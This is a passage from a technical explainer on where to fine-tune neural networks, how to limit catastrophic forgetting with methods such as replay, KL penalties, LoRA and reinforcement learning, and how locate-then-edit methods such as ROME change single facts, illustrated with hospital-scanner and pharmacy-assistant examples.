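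Full fine-tuning changes v as well. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² − b₂² − b₃² constant, and b₂ stays at 1 because no example in the batch uses it. Training therefore ends at v ≈ 1.19 and b₁ = b₃ ≈ 0.84. The network then gets both examples in the batch right, but the old input (0,1,0) gives 1.19 instead of 1, because the last layer, v, changed to fit the new features while b₂ stayed the same.

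If the batch had included an example with x₂, full fine-tuning would have had to get it right too. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are or how large the error is. But it fits the CIFAR-C results, where the first block's lead over full fine-tuning shrank as target data grew. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that freezing layers helps because target data are limited, and that with plenty of data it is better to retrain more of the network.

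### Damaging one block on purpose

With real shifts, nobody knows which layers should change. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by adding random noise to the weights of one block in a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then retrained each block in turn. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Retrained part | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
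|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All layers | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged block always brought accuracy back to about 92%, while retraining a different one usually left it far lower. This is the best evidence that a fault in one part of a network can be repaired by retraining only that part. Only when the noise was in the last layer did retraining another block, the third, work just as well, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the fault was in the retrained block.

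The experiment also guarantees that a local repair exists, because removing the noise from the damaged block would restore the original network. With a new scanner, a local repair may not exist. Full fine-tuning trailed by 4.7 points when the first block was damaged, but by only 0.7 or less otherwise.

### Selecting layers automatically

The most reliable way to find the right block is cross-validation, which retrains each block separately and keeps the version that does best on held-out target images. This procedure produced the best-block figures in the first table. It takes one training run per block, so five for a ResNet-50, and it uses up labelled images. A hospital with 50 scans for validation would measure an accuracy of 93% with a standard error of about 3.6 points. Most of the gains in the first table are smaller than that, so the hospital could easily pick the wrong block.

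Lee and colleagues tried two cheaper criteria that need only one training run. The relative gradient norm divides the size of a layer's gradient by the size of its weights:

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

At each epoch (one pass through the training data), their Auto-RGN method rescales these ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result. Layers with relatively large gradients can change freely, while the others hardly change. Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but it usually did worse than cross-validation. On CIFAR-Flip it reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning and 93.8% for the best block. In the noise experiment it gave the damaged block the highest learning rates and reached at least 92.0% in every case.

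The other criterion, Auto-SNR, uses a signal-to-noise ratio. For each input, it divides the squared average of a layer's gradient entries by their variance, then averages the result over inputs. Layers whose ratio is below a threshold, which must be tuned, stay frozen. Auto-SNR worked about as well as full fine-tuning on some datasets, but its accuracy on CIFAR-Flip was only 17.3%. Choosing the wrong layers can therefore lower accuracy much more than choosing the right ones raises it.

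Gradients have since been used for a different purpose in language models, to save training time and memory. *AdaGradSelect* (2025) describes a method that trains only some of a small model's transformer blocks at each step. It favours the blocks it has selected most often, with some extra exploration in the first epoch, and its accuracy is on a par with full fine-tuning. A large gradient on the target data shows where a small step would reduce the target loss quickly, but not which old behaviours the step would disturb.

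### Adapting without labels

A network can also adapt to new, unlabelled images as they arrive. Lee and colleagues tested this with MEMO, an existing method that makes 32 altered copies of each test image and averages the network's predictions over them. It then changes the weights to lower the entropy of that average, which makes the predictions more confident and more consistent across the copies. The episodic version restores the original weights after each image, while the online version lets the changes accumulate.

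| Adapted part | CIFAR-10-C, episodic | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, episodic | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | – | 46.5 | – |
| All layers | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First block | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Adapting all layers works best if the weights reset after each image. If the changes accumulate, adapting all layers of the ImageNet-C network ruins it, while adapting only the first block improves it slightly. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to distorted features. Without labels, nothing corrects the network if it becomes more confident in wrong answers.

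The drop to 1.8% probably overstates the danger of adapting all layers online. The ImageNet-C experiment used MEMO's published settings without tuning them and tested on only 2,000 images. On CIFAR-10-C, where the settings were tuned, adapting all layers online still beat no adaptation. Experiments with TENT, which updates only normalization layers, were dropped because freezing parts of the network did not have the expected effect.

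### Linear probing before fine-tuning

An earlier rule concerns the order of training. Engineers adapting a general-purpose image network to a new use normally replace its last layer, called the head, with a new one with random weights. Linear probing trains only this head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared it with full fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They tested both methods on images like the training images and on images from ten shifted datasets. In one case they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

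| Method | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning did better on similar images and worse on shifted ones. The reason is much the same as in the three-input example. Training changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data, and the head adjusts to the changed features. Other inputs keep more of their old features, which the new head doesn't fit. For a two-layer linear network, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error that grows with the distance between the starting head and the right one:

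φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|

Here v₀ is the starting head and v* the right one. A random head usually makes φ² large, so they recommend linear probing first, then fine-tuning the whole network. On Living-17, this two-step method changed the features about a twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Even when they used the shifted test images to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

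The mechanism is less well supported than the remedy. In the same Living-17 test, full fine-tuning moved the features of images resembling the training data only about 13% further than those of shifted images. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the two datasets designed to resemble the training data closely, by 92.3% to 82.7% on one of them. It can also do better when the original features are poor.

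Linear probing first would not help in the three-input example, because the head is already right and a feature needs to change. The best probe leaves v at 1, and full fine-tuning then moves it to 1.19 as before. The hospital's classifier also has a trained head, so it is in a similar position if the new scanner has made the old features wrong.

### Tests on other kinds of model

Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, come closest to replicating the link between shifts and layers. They studied five models, with 93 million to 7 billion parameters, that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They retrained each region of a model separately and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size. In all five models, changes in appearance mostly affected the vision encoder, reworded instructions mostly affected the language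 part, and new objects mostly affected both the vision encoder and the part that produces movements.

How far a region's weights move is an imperfect measure of whether that region needs to change, because a large region can compensate for errors elsewhere. But Syed and colleagues found that this distance correlated well with the amount of success restored by retraining each region.

Another test combined changes in appearance, layout, objects and instructions. A model with 7 billion parameters succeeded in 56.1% of attempts when all the trainable weights were in the most affected region, 62.4% when the same number were spread evenly, and 73.4% when they were divided according to each region's estimated need. Full fine-tuning did slightly better, at 74.6%. The three partial methods ranked in the same order for the other four models. Selecting a single block is therefore a poor choice if several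 things have changed, as they would if the hospital's new scanner were in its cancer ward.

Before any retraining, Syed and colleagues use ten unlabelled observations and a stored summary of the source data to estimate how much each region of the network needs updating. Their score combines how far a region's internal activity has shifted with how sensitive the output is to that region's weights. On a real robot with reworded instructions, the resulting update succeeded 21 times out of 30, compared with 22 for full fine-tuning and 7 for an update of about the same size spread evenly across the network. In scenes that the robot had not trained on, the method beat full fine-tuning in all five comparisons, though full fine-tuning ran for a fixed number of epochs and might have done better if stopped earlier. When something hid the target object, the estimated need for updating was spread over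 many layers, and the method had no advantage.

Partial retraining has been less successful in other scientific models. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. Retraining only the normalization layers and the head, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training a new network from scratch. Adding small trainable modules to a frozen network did much better, with an error of 0.0412 on unseen shapes, but full fine-tuning had a lower error of 0.0387. The comparison used a single draw of 1,000 target examples.

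In *HypoLoop*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose which weights of a scientific model to change after each batch of measurements. On the Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid flow, letting the language model choose from the whole network cut the error by 58.8% with DeepSeek and 47.7% with Claude, compared with changing the same number of weights in fixed places. But with DeepSeek choosing, this method did worse than the best ordinary way of using the same measurements on 10 of the 17 tasks scored by prediction error. On one of them, predicting how well chemicals dissolve, it did worse than leaving the model unchanged.

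### What happens to the old data

None of the surgical fine-tuning scores measure accuracy on the source data, but for CIFAR-Flip an upper limit can be calculated. Class y becomes class 9 − y, which is never the same number, so a network that gets 93.8% of the new labels right can get at most 6.2% of the old ones right. That doesn't matter if the old labels are obsolete, but it shows that retraining a single layer can wipe out almost all of the old behaviour.

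The exact solution for a new scanner has the same problem, because a first layer that halves the brightness of new scans also halves the brightness of old ones. If the hospital still uses both scanners, it would have to keep both first layers and switch between them depending on which scanner produced the scan.

Khanna, Vaidyanath and Velu (2023), in *Differentiable Weight Masks for Domain Transfer*, measured accuracy on both the original and the new data. They trained a small image network on one style of picture, such as photographs, and then on another, such as sketches, changing only the last layer. To protect the first style, they learned a mask that sets as many individual weights as possible to zero while keeping accuracy on that style high. They then froze the weights the mask kept and retrained the others on the new style. The table shows how many percentage points this gained or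 lost compared with retraining the whole last layer.

| Source style | Change in source accuracy | Change in target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | +0.9 | −2.8 |
| Art paintings | +4.1 | −2.0 |
| Cartoons | +2.9 | −1.9 |
| Sketches | +8.8 | −8.6 |

The mask reduced forgetting in every case, but it also always lowered accuracy on the new style. A second mask, which Khanna and colleagues derived from how far each weight could move without hurting source accuracy, improved accuracy on the new style but increased forgetting. Simply freezing the weights furthest from the average lowered accuracy on the new style without reducing forgetting. The mask also has to be learned while the source data are still available.

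*Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) seems to avoid this trade-off in language models. It adds LoRA adapters only to layers that change their input substantially, which it defines as those whose input and output vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.85. Finding these layers takes 100 unlabelled examples and a few seconds.

In one experiment, four models were trained on mathematics and then tested on commonsense questions. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary LoRA lowered the commonsense score from 59.1% to 43.8%, while LoRA applied only to selected layers lowered it to 58.1% and did slightly better at mathematics. Training fewer layers explains only part of this difference. In a smaller Llama model, the commonsense score was 25.8% with adapters in every layer, 27.1% with adapters in as many randomly chosen layers as the selective method used, and 31.8%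 with adapters in the selected layers. Selection doesn't always prevent the damage, since the score of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters still fell from 64.4% to 46.2%.

The reason the method works is less clear. Pang and colleagues use similarity to approximate Fisher information on the new task, and the two layer rankings agree closely, but neither accounts for the abilities that the update should preserve. One possible reason is that the new task's Fisher scores tend to be highest in the early and final layers, so selection may skip the middle layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places most general knowledge in the middle layers and finds that ordinary fine-tuning changes the final layer most.

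The commonsense test probably also measures whether a model gives its answer in the expected form. Before any further training, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 32.0%, well below the model with 3 billion, and training it on computer code raised its score to 61.7%. Code is unlikely to have taught it that much common sense. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a change in how the models answer. For the pharmacy assistant, a stable commonsense score would be weak evidence that its refusals had survived.

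## Limiting how far shared weights move

Sometimes no choice of layers isolates the change, so engineers have to train weights that other behaviours rely on. They can still limit the damage by including old examples in the training, penalizing changes to the weights, training fewer parameters, or undoing part of the update afterwards. With language models, they can also have the model write its own training answers, which has greatly reduced forgetting in several experiments.

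### Replaying old data

To use replay, engineers keep a sample of the old training data and add some of it to every batch of new examples. If a change helps the new examples but hurts the old ones, the gradient from the old ones opposes it. In the two-weight model from the first section, suppose each batch contains the new example (1,1), which should now give 3, and the old input (1,0), which should still give 1. Only the weights (1,2) fit both, so training finds the right partial update, which changes only the second weight, without anyone choosing a weight to freeze. But the output for (0,1) doubles, and replay doesn't prevent this because the sample doesn't contain that input.

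A hospital that has kept its old scans can replay them directly. Developers who adapt someone else's language model usually can't replay its training data, because few companies release it. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) replaced the missing data with pages from an open collection of web text. With ρ replayed examples for every new one, training takes 1 + ρ times as much computation. They fine-tuned Qwen models on tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines, and report that replaying these pages, combined with a KL penalty, almost eliminated forgetting without hindering the new task. But ordinary web pages contain few examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request, so they probably give the pharmacy assistant's refusals little direct protection.

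### Penalizing changes to weights or outputs

Elastic weight consolidation needs the old data only once. Before the update, engineers run a sample of old inputs through the network and compute the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which gives one number Fᵢ per weight. They save these numbers with the old weights θᵢ* and then minimize

new loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

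If the old data in the two-weight model consist only of (1,0), the Fisher value F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Training with the penalty then gives (1,2), the same result as the earlier partial update. If the old data are half (1,0) and half (0,1), both Fisher values are 0.5, so the penalty applies to both weights. With λ = 1, training stops at (1.4,1.4), and the model outputs 2.8 for the new example instead of 3. The penalty reduces the damage here by keeping the model from fully learning the new task.

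The penalty can also hold back a harmless update, because the diagonal Fisher values don't account for weight changes whose effects cancel out. For example, if the old data consist only of (1,−1) and λ = 1, the output on the new example reaches only 2.67.

A KL penalty avoids this approximation by comparing the two models' outputs directly:

new loss + β × average KL(updated model ‖ old model)

The old and updated models process the same input at each step, and the penalty grows as their predictions diverge. A large penalty weight β prevents the updated model from learning as well as from forgetting. Riemer and colleagues estimate that this method takes 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, plus the memory for a second copy of the model. LoRA makes the second copy unnecessary, because switching off the added weights recovers the old model.

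The choice of inputs for measuring divergence matters as much as β. Riemer and colleagues use the new training examples, so the penalty needs no old data. For the pharmacy assistant, this penalty would restrain answers to pharmacy questions, which are supposed to change, and would affect other answers only indirectly. Measuring divergence on old inputs solves this problem and requires old prompts but not their correct answers, because the old model's outputs serve as the targets.

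### Training fewer numbers

LoRA limits the directions in which a weight matrix W can move, but not how far it can move. It adds to W a trained product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Their product still has an entry for every position in W, so LoRA can change the effect of all 16.8 million weights.

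LoRA therefore does a poor job of preventing forgetting, as the earlier experiments with trivia and commonsense questions showed. Riemer and colleagues used adapters smaller than 0.5% of the model and still saw severe forgetting after short training runs on small datasets. LoRA's advantages are that it saves memory and that deleting the adapter restores the old model.

Another option is to train only a few per cent of the original weights. Engineers give each weight a score, such as the size of its gradient on the new data, sometimes divided by its Fisher value on the old data. They then train only the highest-scoring weights, setting the gradients of the rest to zero.

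When engineers train only selected weights, those weights have to move further. Suppose a linear model has many weights that would all help equally with a new example. If engineers train only 5% of them, each must move 20 times as far as in a full update, and the sum of the squared movements is also 20 times as large. Selection therefore helps only if the chosen weights matter much less to old inputs than the average weight does. In Khanna and colleagues' experiments, a mask chosen to protect the old images reduced forgetting, but the network always did somewhat worse on the new ones. Sparse memory fine-tuning did better on the trivia questions, but it requires a network designed for it.

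### Mixing old and new weights

Engineers can also weaken an update after training. They take the old weights θ₀ and the new weights θ₁ and compute

θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

Another option is to interpolate between the old and new weights, where λ = 0 gives the old model and λ = 1 the new one. Choosing λ requires no further training, only testing a few values on both old and new tasks. For a small update, the gain on the new task is roughly proportional to λ and the KL divergence from the old model on old data is roughly proportional to λ², so λ = 0.5 keeps about half the gain and a quarter of the divergence. For a large update, neither approximation is reliable, and the interpolated model can be worse than both the old and new models.

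Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OPDArena* on Qwen models trained in mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, some values of λ below 1 gave better results than the fully trained model on both mathematics and unrelated tasks. After reinforcement learning, some values above 1 did so, which means that moving the weights further in the same direction still helped.

### RL's Razor

Why would one kind of training leave so much more room than another? Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for the answer in how each method gets its training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and then makes the successful ones more likely. For a question x, the losses are

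supervised: −log π(y* | x), where y* is the supplied answer

reinforcement: −A(x, y) × log π(y | x), where the model generates y

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and A is the answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same question. Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO, a common version of this method, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

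They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion parameters on picking up a can. Since training harder on a new task usually causes more forgetting, they ran reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with dozens of settings each and compared the best trade-offs between new-task performance and forgetting. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed under reinforcement learning but fell substantially under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

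To find out why, they built a much smaller experiment. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothing. In the digit task, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a network shown a 4 could output 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. One supervised version used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another split the even digits randomly between the labels 0 and 4, and the odd digits between 1 and 5. The reinforcement learning version rewarded any correct label.

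All these versions can reach perfect accuracy, but some require a much larger change than others. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the original network gives probability 0.3 to the label 4, 0.2 to 2, 0.1 to 0, and 0.4 to odd digits. The closest perfectly accurate distribution gives odd digits zero probability and rescales the rest to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Its KL divergence from the original, with outputs drawn from the new distribution, is log(1/0.6) = 0.51. Putting all the probability on 0 is equally accurate, but the divergence is log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

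Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence on the digit task, whichever method had produced the network. A quadratic in KL divergence explained 96% of the variation, while a quadratic in the change in weights, weighted by Fisher information on the old task, explained only 58%. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes essentially this weighted change. In the language models, KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

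Shenfeld and colleagues then used supervised learning to train a network on labels drawn from the closest perfectly accurate distribution for each image. This network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. A second supervised network, trained on labels from a reinforcement-trained network, matched reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore came from the answers the network learned to give, not from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

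They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the fully successful model closest to the original in KL divergence. Intuitively, keeping only the model's own correct answers is the same as the rescaling in the digit example. Real neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions, so for them the theorem describes only a tendency.

A rival explanation was that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates to a low-precision number format that rounds very small changes to zero. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed identically.

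### How well does divergence predict forgetting?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest Llama model, in percentage points. The loss is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, including two tests of safety behaviour. A negative loss is an improvement.

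| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

But they found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence on the new task. The Pearson correlation was 0.52 across 18 runs with two small models.

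This figure probably understates the link because it combines tasks with very different divergences. The divergence reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles but never exceeded 61 on the other two tasks. Calculated separately for each task from the same published values, the correlation is about 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks. These correlations are rough because each task has only six runs, and they depend heavily on the large gap between supervised and reinforcement learning.

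Divergence was less informative within supervised fine-tuning. When a small Qwen model was trained on exam questions, a run with a divergence of 3.0 lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a run with a divergence of 9.2 lost 11.9. No single value is safe for every task either, since the same model lost only 3.0 points with a divergence of 25.0 on instruction following.

A larger problem is that divergence on the new task doesn't measure change on other tasks. Xu and colleagues measured both using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL. When they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics through reinforcement learning, its predictions changed by 0.041 on mathematics and 0.003 on other tasks, and its accuracy on the other tasks rose slightly. They also trained the model to imitate the predictions of a larger model that had received no special training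 in mathematics. This changed its predictions by only 0.006 on mathematics but by 0.010 on other tasks, where its accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Measuring change only on mathematics would therefore have wrongly suggested that imitation was safer. Across their experiments, change on the other tasks predicted forgetting more consistently than change on the new task did.

### Training on the model's own answers

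Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. both attribute most of reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just generated. Shenfeld et al. found that training on the model's own correct answers gave much the same trade-off as GRPO. Learning from both good and bad answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. When Chen et al. removed the KL penalty from their version of GRPO, the trade-off hardly changed, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions.

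The answers have to be fairly recent. When Chen and colleagues generated correct answers once, before training, the models still forgot a lot. When they generated new answers at the start of each epoch, supervised fine-tuning reached its usual accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. This takes considerably less compute than generating answers at every step.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model sometimes gives, and the pharmacy assistant is unlikely to give the right dose for a new drug it has never encountered. Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that even reinforcement learning causes forgetting when the new behaviour is far from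 anything the model already does.

Self-distillation is meant to combine outside information with the model's own answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a question and an example answer, while the student's contains only the question. The student generates a response, and training moves its prediction for each token towards the teacher's. On a set of tool-use problems, a Qwen model solved 42% without examples and 100% with them, so the examples made the teacher more accurate than the student.

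After being trained with this method on natural disasters from 2025, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. It also learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and 4 times as long. The method did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters, which was not good enough at learning from examples in its prompt. Models trained this way also picked up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text.

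Later results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SDPO, a similar method whose teacher sees feedback, and reports that it balances learning and forgetting better than GRPO on programming problems. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. With a fixed teacher, SDPO scored 56.4% on a mathematics test after the first stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, it had fallen to 34.4% on mathematics and to 9.9% on tool use, where the original model had scored 48.9%. A version that continually updated the teacher to follow the student dropped almost to zero after the third stage. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

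The two results are compatible, because a method can work well for one update and still accumulate damage over four. Wang and colleagues also found that SDPO did the most harm to tasks moderately similar to the new one, while very similar and very different tasks usually improved. If the same is true of refusals, an assistant's refusals of questions about poisoning may be at particular risk when it learns about doses.

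### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples or a substitute | Grows with the amount replayed | Forgets what the sample lacks |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Old inputs, once | Two stored numbers per weight | Diagonal Fisher values misjudge the damage |
| KL penalty | Old or new inputs | About 1.5 times the computation | Blocks learning, or misses changes on other inputs |
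| LoRA | New examples only | Less memory than full fine-tuning | Forgets despite its small size |
| Selected weights | New examples, often old ones too | One scoring pass | Selected weights move further |
| Interpolation | Old and new test sets | Repeated testing | Gives up some of the new learning |
| Reinforcement learning | Questions and a way to score answers | Many generated answers per question | Can't reinforce answers the model never gives |
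| Self-distillation | Questions with example answers or feedback | About 2.5 times the computation | Can build up errors over several updates |

These methods can be combined. A hospital might use replay and a KL penalty together and then test a few interpolations. Reinforcement learning is less useful for its tumour classifier, because each scan has only one right label rather than several equally good answers.

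### What an average divergence can hide

Suppose the old pharmacy assistant refused a certain kind of harmful request 99% of the time, and the updated one refuses it 1% of the time. If we count only whether the assistant refuses, the KL divergence on these requests is

0.99 × log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5

If such requests make up 1 in 1,000 inputs and outputs on all other inputs are unchanged, the average divergence is 0.0045. Moving a probability from 50% to 55% on every input would produce a slightly larger average, about 0.0050. A limit of 0.01 on the average would allow about 1 input in 450 to change from almost certain refusal to almost certain compliance.

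The engineers may not see any of these inputs. A random sample of 100, the number Chen and colleagues used to estimate divergence, has about a 90% chance of containing none. A sample would need about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

The same problem affects training. Replay and KL penalties weight each input by how often it appears, so a type of request that makes up 0.1% of the data has little influence on the update. Engineers can include more of these requests. If these requests made up 10% of the sample, the same reversal would raise the average divergence to 0.45, which would be hard to overlook. But this works only for cases that someone has thought of and has examples of, so the hospital can't do it for a rare tumour it has never scanned.

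## Correcting single facts in a trained model

When a country elects a new president, a language model trained before the election still outputs the old president's name. Only one fact has changed, so training on a large batch of examples seems excessive. Model editing methods are designed to change the answer to one question, and to rewordings of it, without changing anything else. The best-known ones, locate-then-edit methods, find the layer that retrieves the fact and calculate a small change to a weight matrix there.

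### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a search method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores the original internal activity at one layer and one token. The effect of restoring it is

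P(Seattle, with noise and one activity restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

A large effect means the restored activity carries information about the fact. Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at the last token of the subject's name. These came mainly from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention, which moves information between tokens.

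### Writing a new value into the weights

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first helps produce a vector k, the key, and the second, W, turns the key into a value v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which each key retrieves a value, so changing a fact means associating one key k\* with a new value v\*.

Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), takes the key from the last token of the subject's name and averages it over 50 short random texts placed before the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original. Finally, ROME solves

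minimize ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

where the columns of K₀ and V₀ are the old keys and values. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), with C = K₀K₀ᵀ

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how large the old keys' components typically are in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change towards directions where those components are usually small.

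The two-weight model from the first section is a very small store of this kind. Its weights are (1,1), and the key (1,1) should now give 3. If the old keys (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common, ROME changes the weights to (1.5,1.5), the same as the full update. If (1,0) is nine times as common as (0,1), ROME changes them to (1.1,1.9), so the output changes by 0.1 for the common key and 0.9 for the rare one.

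ROME guarantees the new fact and does its best for the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (2024) reverses this priority by restricting the update to the null space of the old keys, meaning the directions that none of them use. If P is the projection onto those directions, then PK₀ = 0, and for any update Δ

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The outputs for the old keys therefore can't change. If the only old key is (1,0), the result is (1,2). If the old keys include both (1,0) and (0,1), no free direction remains for the edit, so a practical version has to allow edits in directions that the old keys barely use. The same projection can protect refusals instead of facts.

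Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, treat both methods as limits of one objective. It comes from MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit thousands of facts at once:

λ₁ × ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂ × ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values. As λ₁ grows without limit, the update fits the new facts exactly, as in ROME. As λ₂ grows without limit, the update preserves the old facts exactly, as in AlphaEdit. Any setting in between allows some error on both.

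### Reliability, generalization and locality

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores.

| Score | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question | Other ways of asking, and often anything after the answer |
| Generalization | Whether it gives the new answer to paraphrases | Facts that follow from the new one |
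| Locality | Whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same | Any question that is not in the test |

Measured locality depends heavily on which unrelated questions the test contains. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset that draws them from a wide range of facts, Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. Their own dataset, CounterFact, contains questions about similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris. The model gave the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer for 78.1% of these neighbours before editing, 40.4% after fine-tuning and 75.4% after ROME.

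Even this test doesn't cover other facts about the edited subject, and these are at particular risk. When a question begins with the subject's name, the key at the end of the name can't depend on the words that follow. Changing what the model retrieves for "France" to update the country's president could therefore affect questions about its capital. ROME's penalty on "[subject] is a" offers some protection, but only for one kind of sentence.

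Locality scores are also a poor guide to how an edited model handles unusual inputs. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, edited image models for tasks such as recognizing vehicles on snow, then tested them on corrupted images. All the editing methods tended to make the models less robust, although those that changed fewer weights could preserve more robustness. An edited tumour classifier could likewise pass its tests on clear scans but be worse than before at classifying blurred ones.

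### Facts that follow from the edited one

When a country gets a new president, the answers to related questions also change, including who lives in the official residence and which party governs, but locate-then-edit methods change only the association they are given. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Similarly, a model edited to name the new president might still give that person's old job when asked about them by name.

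Sometimes an edit does spread to related statements, but unreliably. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then generated text saying that he was known for inventing the first vaccine and had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. These fabricated details fit the new profession, so the edit did more than replace one word. If engineers edited the maximum dose of a drug in the pharmacy assistant, its answers might still give the old dosing schedule or give a fabricated new one.

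### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

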